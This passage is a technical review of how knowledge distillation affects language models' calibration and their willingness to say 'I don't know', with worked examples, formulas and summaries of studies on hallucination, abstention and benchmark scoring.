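A developer can also do the student's doubting for it, as described earlier, by keeping only the sampled answers that are right. This has a cost. In the first kind of case, the sampled answer and the truth are both "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 (once the kind of case is fixed, the teacher's sample and the outcome are independent). In the second kind, the figures are 0.36 and 0.16. The developer throws away everything else. The share of "yes" among the answers that survive is

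$$\frac{0.81 + 0.36}{0.81 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.16} = \frac{1.17}{1.34} \approx 0.87$$

Most of this rise occurs within each kind of case. Filtering squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, and a student that could tell the kinds apart would learn 0.99 instead of 0.9 for the easier cases and 0.69 instead of 0.6 for the harder ones. The rest comes from a change in the mix of cases, because the filter keeps 82% of the easier ones but only 52% of the harder ones.

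The problem comes from dropping cases, not from requiring correct answers. If the developer kept sampling on every question until the teacher got it right, each question would appear once with its true answer, and the student would learn 0.75, as in ordinary training on true labels. In practice, a developer will give up on some questions, mostly the hard ones.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The derivation above uses the forward version. With the reverse version, common in on-policy distillation, the best single output comes from averaging the teacher's log-odds instead of its probabilities. This makes little difference here, since the student learns 0.79. But if the teacher gave 0.999 and 0.6, the average probability would be 0.80, while the student would learn 0.97 with the reverse version. A few nearly certain judgements can therefore outweigh many doubtful ones, which is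 a concern when the teacher has seen the worked solution.

| What the student learns from | Probability it gives "yes" | Overconfidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities, forward divergence | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Teacher's probabilities, reverse divergence | 0.79 | +0.04 | 0.189 |
| Answers sampled at the teacher's probabilities | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Sampled answers, only the right ones kept | 0.87 | +0.12 | 0.203 |
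| Teacher's most likely answer | 1.00 | +0.25 | 0.250 |

The teacher's Brier score is 0.165. Even the best student does slightly worse, because it lacks the teacher's knowledge of which kind of case it is facing, and calibration doesn't replace that knowledge.

### Deferring to an expert

A simple philosophical principle about deferring to experts gives the same figure of 0.75. If you learn that an expert's credence, her degree of confidence, is 0.9, then yours should be 0.9. If you think her credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, yours should be the average, 0.75. The best-known principle of this sort, the Principal Principle, treats objective chance as the expert. Hall (2004), in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance*, describes it as the central link between chance and rational confidence. For example, if all you know about how a coin will land is that it has a 50% chance of landing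 heads, you should be 50% confident of heads.

Deferring to human experts is more complicated than deferring to chances. Dorst and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, point out that many experts are modest, meaning they aren't certain they deserve deference. For modest experts, the most popular versions of the simple principle lead to inconsistency. Some weaker versions avoid this, but they let you defer to someone while regarding her as an anti-expert. Dorst and colleagues propose a middle way: deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions rather than your own.

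Their proposal suggests a useful test for students. The user in the example could be offered a bet that wins 20 if the answer is "yes" and loses 80 if it is "no", which is worth taking only if the probability of "yes" is above 80%. A user who goes by the teacher's probabilities bets only in the first kind of case and gains 5 per question on average. A user who goes by the student's 0.75 never bets and gains nothing. If the student learned 0.87 or 1.0 instead, the user always bets and loses 5 per question on average. The teacher's probabilities are therefore the better guide when both are available, but the calibrated student at least doesn't lead its user into bad bets.

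Distillation differs from both deference and testimony because the student's training doesn't depend on whether the teacher deserves to be believed. Choosing a good teacher is therefore entirely up to the developer.

### The same pattern in language models

Two studies of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, closely resemble the worked example. Calibration is easy to measure in pretraining because the outcome is the token that comes next in the text.

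In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained students with 300 million parameters on the output of an almost perfectly calibrated teacher with 3 billion. They wanted to save storage space, since a teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text could take up 128 petabytes with a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's. An obvious shortcut is to store only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

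Training students on only the teacher's top few tokens badly damaged their calibration. Students that learned from the full probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, compared with 0.106 for those given the top 3 tokens and 0.047 for those given the top 12. The problem mostly went away at about 100 tokens per position.

Storing only the teacher's top answers makes the student more confident in them than the teacher was, because the student's probabilities must sum to one. If the teacher gives Cleisthenes 70%, Solon 20% and Pericles 10%, and the developer stores only the first two names, the loss is lowest when the student gives Cleisthenes 78% and Solon 22%. If the developer stores only the first, the student learns to give Cleisthenes 100%. The probability of the dropped answers goes to the ones that remain, mostly to the most likely one.

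Anshumann and colleagues addressed this by sampling tokens according to the teacher's probabilities instead of taking the most probable ones. With about 12 different tokens per position, the student's ECE was 0.008, practically the same as with the full probabilities. Sampling also worked better for a 3-billion-parameter student of Llama-3-8B, where 12 sampled tokens gave an ECE of 0.002 and the top 12 gave 0.047. The choice of selection method therefore changed the calibration error by a factor of about twenty, even with the same number of tokens.

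*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares students with 198 million parameters that learned either from the teacher's full distribution or from only its most likely token. The teachers came in seven sizes, all with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.004 and 0.006. Students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated, while those trained on the top token were overconfident. When training grew from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, calibration improved for the full-distribution students and got worse for the top-token students. More training doesn't fix this kind of overconfidence, because the student gets better at predicting the teacher's top token instead of matching its probabilities.

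The overconfident students were well calibrated when measured against the teacher's most likely token instead of the real next token. Likewise, the student in the worked example that learned 1.0 is right to be certain that the teacher will answer "yes". Its confidence is calibrated as a prediction of what the teacher will say, but anyone who reads it as a prediction about the world will overestimate its reliability.

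These results support the derivation well, but only for next-token prediction with teachers that were already calibrated. A model's probability that a text continues with "Cleisthenes" can be accurate even if its confidence in its own answers to history questions doesn't match how often they are true.

### When the teacher is overconfident

If the teacher's probabilities are wrong, the student's best output is still their average, so its error on a group of questions equals the teacher's average error on that group. Suppose the teacher in the example gives 0.99 and 0.81 where the true chances are 0.9 and 0.6. The student learns 0.90 instead of 0.75, so it is overconfident by 0.15, which is also the teacher's average overconfidence.

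In *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) studied calibration in image classifiers to explain why a larger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. They suspected that larger teachers were too overconfident to imitate. When they softened the teachers' probabilities, most of the students became more accurate, but by less than half a percentage point.

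Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They used 17 pretrained image classifiers as teachers and trained two kinds of student from each on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They measured each teacher's accuracy and its adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that uses the probabilities of all the classes and puts equally many examples in each group. The teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy very well, with an R² of 0.92 for one kind of student and 0.90 for the other (1 would be perfect prediction). The teacher's accuracy predicted it much less well, with an R² of 0.68 and 0.56.

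The study relates the teacher's calibration to the student's accuracy, so it does not show that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students. Its explanation is also about accuracy. An overconfident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, so its output is close to the correct label, which the student already has. This leaves little of the soft targets from which Hinton and colleagues' student learned about digits it had never seen.

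The seventeen teachers also differ in many ways besides calibration. A second experiment partly addresses this by using temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes how confident the teacher is but not which class it predicts, so its accuracy stays the same. With standard distillation, students of the softened (less confident) teachers gained between 0.13 and 0.99 percentage points across six pairs of related networks. This is better evidence of a causal effect, but softening changes both the teacher's calibration and how much information its probabilities give about the other classes, and either could be responsible for the gain.

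The student of an overconfident teacher need not be overconfident if it also learns from another source. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) found that ordinary distillation left an image classifier poorly calibrated. They then trained students on both the teacher's probabilities for the original pictures and the true labels of altered pictures, such as blends of two images. In every teacher-student pairing they tried on CIFAR-100, the student had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its teacher.

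### Making the teacher doubt more

Another approach is to correct the teacher before the student learns from it. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation. The results are less favourable to calibration than the method's name suggests.

The method first retrains the teacher with a loss that favors spreading probability across answers on questions where the teacher is wrong or unsure. It then corrects the teacher's remaining mistakes by moving some probability from a wrong top answer to the right one, leaving the other answers unchanged. With the settings in the main experiments, if a teacher gives 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the right one, the method moves 0.4, so the student trains on 0.4 for the wrong class and 0.5 for the right one.

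Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the method on five text-classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request (a dataset called Banking77). The teacher was BERT, a language model from 2018, and the students were smaller versions of it. The method improved accuracy. The smaller of two students averaged 92.5% over the five tasks, against 88.2% with ordinary distillation, and its accuracy on Banking77 rose from 80.8% to 91.2%. The improvement was largest on tasks with many classes. It was small on two tasks with only two classes, which makes sense because the teacher has just one number to pass on there.

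The calibration results depend on which answers are counted. On wrong answers alone, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) on Banking77 was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three rival methods. But every wrong answer has an accuracy of zero, so this figure is just the student's average confidence when it is wrong. A model that gave 1% confidence to everything would do better on this measure. Over all answers, the student's ECE was 0.36, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the rivals. The student's overall ECE was also worse than all three rivals' on each of the other four tasks.

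The student had become underconfident, so it was not well calibrated. It was right far more often than its confidence suggested, as one would expect, since its teacher had been trained to doubt itself more than its record justified. The paper argues that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, which is reasonable where a wrong answer does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

The student's discrimination did improve, with its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones on Banking77 at an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.83 after ordinary distillation. Such a student may be quite useful, because a developer with some labelled examples could rescale its confidence afterwards without changing how its answers rank. Giving good discrimination to a student that has only the right average confidence is much harder.

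### A student too small to match its teacher

A small student often can't reproduce a large teacher's probabilities, however long it trains. The derivation partly accounts for this by grouping together questions that the student can't tell apart. But it requires that the student can set its confidence freely for each group. A very small network may not be able to do this, and then nothing guarantees calibration.

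*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports such a mismatch. Its small students had well-calibrated probabilities, as described above, but on tokens where they were unsure, the larger teachers were noticeably surer. The paper interprets this as a sign that the student hasn't learned unlikely outcomes properly. That may be right, but a student with less information than its teacher would show the same pattern even if its training had worked perfectly, like the student above that rightly learned 50% from a teacher that was always 99% sure. A gap between the two models' confidence is therefore not evidence that distillation has spoiled the student's calibration, which has to be checked against actual outcomes.

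*Distillation Scaling Laws* also compared the forward and reverse divergences, using a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and a student with 546 million. The student's loss on real text was 2.42 with the forward divergence and 2.70 with the reverse. Loss measures overall prediction and doesn't isolate calibration, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the worked example.

Huang's method has the student output a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set is sized to contain the teacher's distribution with a guaranteed frequency, so a poor student produces large, vague sets. This doesn't improve the student, but it lets users see how much the student is missing.

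### One answer per question

In the worked example, one sampled answer per question was enough to teach the student 0.75. This is compatible with the narrower spread that Cui and Pei found in students trained this way, because the example assumes that the student can't tell the questions apart and therefore learns the average of their sampled answers.

A student that can tell the questions apart, or memorise them, can become overconfident if it is trained on only one sampled answer to each. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the sample will usually be "yes" but sometimes "no", and the student can reduce its loss by becoming certain of either one. Of ten students trained on separate samples, nine might become certain of "yes" and one of "no". Their average probability for "yes" would still be 90%, but no single student would have the right confidence.

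Cui and Pei's experiment with language models used GPT-2, released in 2019, as the teacher, ten copies of a smaller version of it as students, and questions from biomedicine. They drew 1,000 responses from each model, and the students' responses were visibly less spread out than the teacher's. Cui and Pei also prove that the students' responses must be less spread out on average as long as the students taken together are no more varied than the teacher. This condition held for at least 99.96% of their prompts.

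When Cui and Pei slightly changed the students' starting parameters before training, the students agreed less with the teacher and with each other, even though they had all learned from the same answers. So a student's confidence on a given question may depend partly on chance differences between training runs.

Sampling more teacher responses per question did not reduce the variance between separately trained students in Cui and Pei's language models. It was 0.015 with one response per question, 0.016 with three and 0.017 with five. Averaging k independent responses makes the variance of the noise in the training target fall as 1/k, and Cui and Pei prove that in linear regression the variance between students falls at the same rate. More responses did bring the language models' answers closer to the true ones, with average similarity rising from 0.32 to 0.35 with five responses, and to 0.37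 with the two methods that Cui and Pei propose. The students also followed the teacher more closely in which questions produced varied answers, but the best of them did no better at this than a student trained only on the true answers.

The evidence for narrowing is somewhat mixed. In another experiment, 20 students trained on the same fixed set of GPT-2's answers varied their wording very slightly more than GPT-2 did. Variation in wording also doesn't measure a model's confidence that an answer is right, since a student could phrase one wrong answer in many ways.

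Some of Cui and Pei's simpler experiments bear more directly on calibration, and they seem to show more than Cui and Pei claim. They trained small classifiers on the teacher's most likely label, as when the student was taught 1.0 in the worked example. On a dataset about types of forest, a logistic regression student matched its teacher's accuracy of 72%, but its average entropy was about half the teacher's (0.41 against 0.80). Cui and Pei count this difference as insignificant because the ranges of entropy across individual test examples overlap. That is a very demanding standard with 10,000 test examples, and the averages are far apart. Two models with the same accuracy and such different certainty can hardly both be calibrated. On the smallest datasets, the teacher was already nearly certain, and the student's entropy stayed close to the teacher's.

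### Confidence figures in the teacher's text

The favourable result applies to the probability that the student assigns to an answer, not to confidence figures that it copies from the teacher's text.

In the example, suppose the teacher writes "yes, 90%" in the first kind of case and "yes, 60%" in the second. Both statements are accurate. The student can't tell the two kinds apart, so it learns to write each statement half the time, at random. Its "yes" is right 75% of the time, whichever figure it gives. The figures average 75%, so the student's overconfidence gap is zero, but each figure is off by 15 points. Its ECE is 0.15, and its AUROC is 0.5.

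The student has learned how often its teacher gives 90% confidence, but it has not learned when that figure is right. A user could recover the right figure by asking the same question many times and averaging the results, but few users will.

The errors cancel out here because teacher and student both always answer "yes" and are right equally often. If the teacher instead samples its answers and states its probability for the answer it gives, it is right 67% of the time and its stated confidence averages 67%. The student reproduces the same mix of answers and probabilities, so its confidence also averages 67%, but it is right only 62.5% of the time. The student's stated confidence reflects the teacher's accuracy, just as a copied "almost certain" does. For this reason, some researchers train the student's stated confidence on its own success rate instead.

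### When the questions change

The student's 0.75 depends on the mix of cases in its training data. Suppose the two kinds of case were equally common in training, but the harder kind makes up 80% of users' questions. "Yes" is then right only 66% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), so the student, which still gives 0.75, is overconfident by 0.09. The teacher is as well calibrated as before because it gives 0.9 or 0.6 depending on the case.

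A student can inherit good calibration from its teacher and lose it once users ask questions unlike those in the training data, while the teacher stays calibrated. The teacher has information the student lacks, so it can adjust its probabilities to the change. A developer who tests both models only on questions like those in the training data won't notice any difference in their calibration.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether a student's confidence falls when the questions become unfamiliar. They trained models on the bank messages and then gave them requests from other datasets. Their student's confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar requests with an AUROC of 0.95 on one dataset and 0.97 on another. The best rival method was only about a point behind in each case, so ordinary students could also tell them apart. But this test measures only whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar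 requests, and a student can pass it while still being far too sure of its answers to them.

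## Can a student learn from its teacher what it does not know?

A student model should respond "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. But it can't reliably learn when to do so by copying its teacher, because the teacher's "I don't know" responses depend on what the teacher knows, and the two models know different things. ("Know" here means only that a model can regularly give the right answer.)

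Suppose we ask a teacher model and its student who was archon, or chief magistrate, of Athens in 508 BC. The answer is Isagoras. The teacher and the student may each know this or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The student knows | The student doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher knows and says "Isagoras" | Copying trains the student to say what it knows | Copying trains the student to guess |
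| The teacher doesn't know and says so | Copying trains the student to withhold an answer | Copying trains the student to admit ignorance |

The case where only the student knows is less rare than it may look, because many teachers are now no larger than their students, and a student whose pretraining included newer or more specialised text will know things its teacher doesn't. The table covers only teachers that admit their ignorance. If the teacher guesses instead, the student learns to guess in the bottom row too.

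Saying "Isagoras" does no harm in itself, since it's true and training may simply teach the student this fact. But the student has also practiced answering obscure questions about magistrates with a Greek name. If a user asks who was archon ten years after Isagoras, it may well answer with another Greek name.

The averaging argument from the last section applies here too. Suppose a student can answer all of a set of easy questions and none of a set of hard ones. Its teacher can answer 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and says "I don't know" to the rest. If the student can tell easy from hard but can't tell which questions will defeat its teacher, it learns to say "I don't know" to a random 10% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. On 100 new questions of each kind, it abstains about 40 times, as its teacher would. It should abstain 100 times, and 10 of its 40 abstentions are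 on questions it could have answered. (A developer who always takes the student's single likeliest response may see more abstention on the hard questions, because the other 70% of its probability is spread over many names.)

### Statements about the speaker

"Paris is in France" is true whoever says it, but "I don't know who the archon was" is about the speaker, so it can be true when the teacher writes it and false when the student repeats it word for word. The same goes for "I am 90% sure", and for "almost certain", which also describes the speaker's confidence even though it leaves out the "I".

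Someone who hears a friend say "I don't know" learns that the friend doesn't know, and rarely mistakes this for a fact about themselves. Distillation trains the student to produce the same words as the teacher, and no step changes the "I" to the teacher's name. Changing it wouldn't help much. "R1 doesn't know who the archon was" would still be true when the student said it, but the user would learn little about what the student knows.

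Other admissions of ignorance remain true when a student copies them from its teacher, because they aren't about the speaker. "Nobody knows when Cleisthenes died" is about the surviving evidence, and "the passage doesn't give a date" is about the passage. Most tests of abstention use questions that call for such answers, so they reveal less than one might expect about whether a student has learned the limits of its own knowledge.

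### A small model trained on a larger one's answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024) ran an early test of the problem in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that a model learns either to guess or to withhold information when its training data contains different knowledge from what it already has. The student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and the teacher was the 13-billion-parameter version.

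To make the training data, the researchers asked a model many trivia questions, kept its correct answers, and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They made one set from the 13B model's answers and another from the 7B model's own. They then trained a 7B model on each set and tested both on the same 17,524 new questions. The averages over five epochs (passes through the training data) were as follows.

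| LLaMA 7B trained on | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model's answers | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the larger model's student gave about twice as many wrong answers as the model trained on its own answers. It also gave more right answers, and both counts rose by 787, so it attempted nearly 1,600 more questions and got half of them right. Blind guesses would not have been right that often, so the model trained on its own answers must have been withholding some that it could have given.

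The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the mismatch. The 13B model got more questions right, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and the student may have learned only to say it less often. Wee and Baghdadi give this as the likely reason for the drop in abstentions. A cleaner test would keep the number of "I don't know" labels fixed and change only which questions have them. The increase in wrong answers also varied widely, from 44% after two epochs to 234% after four.

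### Fine-tuning on new facts

Leo Gao, John Schulman and others had conjectured that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

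The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. When it was doing best on held-out questions, it had picked up only a few of them, and removing them all from the training data made almost no difference. With longer training it did learn them, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A linear formula describes the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

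Accuracy is in percentage points, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

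Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". Without this change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones.

Here the "I don't know" labels came from testing the same model that would learn from them, so they matched what that model didn't know. A developer could do the same in distillation by questioning the student before training and changing the teacher's answers to "I don't know" wherever the student fails. This requires many attempts per question and a way to grade the answers, which is harder for essays than for trivia.

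Training a student only on facts it is sure of would go too far. PaLM 2-S did worse after training on facts it always got right (40.5%) than after training on facts it sometimes got right (43.6%). Training on facts a model only sometimes gets right seems to help it use them.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain the damage in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about people it knew for three of the attributes, and about only new people for the fourth. Its accuracy on the fourth attribute fell by more than half for the people it already knew.

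Mixing familiar facts about the same attribute into the training data made the decline much gentler, until the new facts dominated. A few facts about a wholly unfamiliar subject can therefore do more harm than a larger number mixed with familiar ones. This is a concern for distillation because a teacher may well know a whole subject that its student knows nothing about. Dang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the words around it. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored the weight on the name and repaired much of the damage.

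*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations. Training that always rewards an answer might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows. New facts might use up limited capacity and push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model which countries up to a million made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, and training rewarded it equally for answering with either. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places it had known by 39 percentage points, while learning random identifiers never lowered it by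 more than 4. At 10,000 places, the researchers also tested two intermediate kinds of name. The losses for the four kinds were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they were larger the more closely the model's representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y to an old question by

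$$\delta = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, u_a is the vector for the new fact's answer and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. A random identifier pushes just as hard towards "Greece", but its overlap with Milan is small.

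Interference seems the best supported of the three explanations for this kind of damage. It is less clear how it fits with the changes in attention that Dang and colleagues found. Kaplan and colleagues saw almost the same forgetting when they froze the attention layers, which set how much weight each word gets, and trained only the other layers. The shift in attention away from the name may therefore be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause.

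The remedy they recommend is a form of distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy of it as the teacher, and continued training with new facts included. An added term in the loss penalised the student for moving away from the frozen copy's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning had reduced accuracy on facts the model knew by about 15 points, while this self-distillation reduced it by about 2 and came within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and responses, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

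This is evidence against the general claim that distillation makes models hallucinate. The teacher was an earlier version of the student with no extra information, so their knowledge hardly differed, and the teacher's probabilities helped the student retain what it already knew. The new facts came from ordinary training labels. What a student loses depends on how much its teacher's knowledge differs from its own and on what else is in the training data.

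However, "hallucination" in this work means a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test the model on questions it had never been able to answer. A student could keep every old fact and still make up an archon's name when asked about an unfamiliar year. Their experiment is good evidence about forgetting, but it adds little to Wee and Baghdadi's evidence about the guessing in the top right of the table.

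### Abstention in distilled models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison involving distilled models, collects over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, so a large teacher's greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that it has better abstention to pass on.

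Two of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 (a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning traces), were students of R1. They abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They often invented the missing information and calculated an answer from it. Their own reasoning traces contained more doubt than their final answers did.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this drop in abstention to training for reasoning, so distillation may not be the cause. In another family of models, abstention also fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a stage in which the model doesn't copy a teacher. The researchers didn't test R1 itself, so we can't tell whether its students lost an ability it had or inherited a fault from it. The knowledge mismatch doesn't explain much of the drop either. If the dog's weight is missing, no model knows it,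 so a refusal copied from R1 would have been right for its students too. The main exception is questions about recent events, where the right response depends on when the model's training data ends.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the reasoning models it studied could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers didn't indicate this.

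Distillation can also improve abstention. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), students learned from both a strong and a weak teacher, using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer. A Qwen student correctly abstained 71.6% of the time and a Llama student 73.0%, both more often than the strong teacher. But the student can see the passage as well as its teacher can, so it is easier to teach the student to recognize this kind of ignorance than other kinds.

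*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) directly compares distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, using students with up to 3.8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Many of the questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". Students trained on a teacher's responses kept fewer of their original refusals than students trained on human-written responses to the same prompts. The difference was only a few points, and it disappeared for a model whose refusals were already unstable. Rerunning that model with different random seeds turned 27% of its refusals into stereotyped answers. A researcher who doesn't account for this noise could easily mistake it for an effect of distillation.

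Adding examples of refusal to the training data, which looks like an obvious repair, made students withhold answers they could give. Even when these examples made up only 1% of the data, students began to choose "unknown" on most science questions that offered it, although it was never the right answer to those questions. The worst student chose it on 95% of them. The same students were as accurate as before when the option was absent, so they had learned to choose "unknown" without learning when it applies.

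### Accuracy and guessing

A developer who checks only a student's accuracy won't notice any of this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises the assumption that a student which matches its teacher on the main score has kept everything else that matters. It calls this the retention assumption.

Recent test results show that a model can rank near the top in accuracy and still often answer wrongly when it could decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy in November. Its hallucination rate was 59%. The firm's figure for Google's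 Gemini 4 Argon, in October, was 4%.

A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate, since it can get near zero by declining to answer almost every question. On a September leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The rate can also fall a lot when knowledge increases only a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

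These figures don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the models differ in size, data and training, and the test doesn't pair students with their teachers. But the figures suggest that a developer can't predict from a teacher's accuracy how often it will write a guess when it should write "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training and grading encourage models to guess even without a teacher. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right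 scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025) also criticized this kind of grading when it launched its own test.

In distillation this pressure can act twice, first by shaping the teacher whose text the student copies, and again when a developer picks the student with the best benchmark score.

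Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. Applied to Wee and Baghdadi's averages, these penalties change which of the two 7B models comes out ahead.

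| Grading | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the 13B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| 50% threshold | 6,339 | 6,339 |
| 90% threshold | 707 | −5,592 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because neither model could adjust to a threshold it hadn't been told about. Still, a developer using an ordinary benchmark would choose the larger model's student, even though the other student would be much better for a user who wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right.

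## What happens when the teacher has seen the answer and the student has not?

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start with the same knowledge, but only the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution or other privileged context. Training still pushes the student to write as if it had seen that context.

### How the student picks up the teacher's certainty

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the method. In SDFT, the solution comes from the dataset. In SDPO, the student attempts each question several times, a program checks the attempts, and a correct one goes into the teacher's prompt. Both versions then reduce the reverse divergence from student to teacher at every token of the student's text, including its confidence figure. In symbols, the loss is

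$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where π_θ is the model, x is the question, z is the privileged context and y_{<t} is the student's text before token t. The average is over questions, contexts and the student's texts.

Suppose the student gets 60% of some type of chemistry question right and writes "Confidence: 0.6" after each answer, so it is calibrated. The teacher has a correct solution in its prompt, so it gives "0.6" a low probability and "1.0" a high one. The student can then reduce its loss by writing "1.0" more often, even if its answers are no more likely to be right. The teacher's certainty was justified because it had the solution, which the student won't have when a user asks the question.

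### Three propositions

Zhang and colleagues state the problem as three propositions. Let R be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of a right answer given only the question X is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the chance given the privileged context Z as well is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

Proposition 1 is that the teacher's chance of success can't be computed from the question alone. It assumes that I(R; Z | X) > 0, meaning that the context carries some information about whether the answer is right that the question doesn't. The best prediction of μ_T from the question, measured by squared error, is then μ(X), the student's own success rate, and some error always remains:

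$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\big] > 0$$

Proposition 2 is that privileged context lowers the entropy of the teacher's text. It assumes that the context Z carries information about the text A beyond what X provides, so that I(A; Z | X) > 0. It follows from the standard identity H(A | X) = H(A | X, Z) + I(A; Z | X). Zhang and colleagues add that the reverse divergence then forces the student to become equally sharp.

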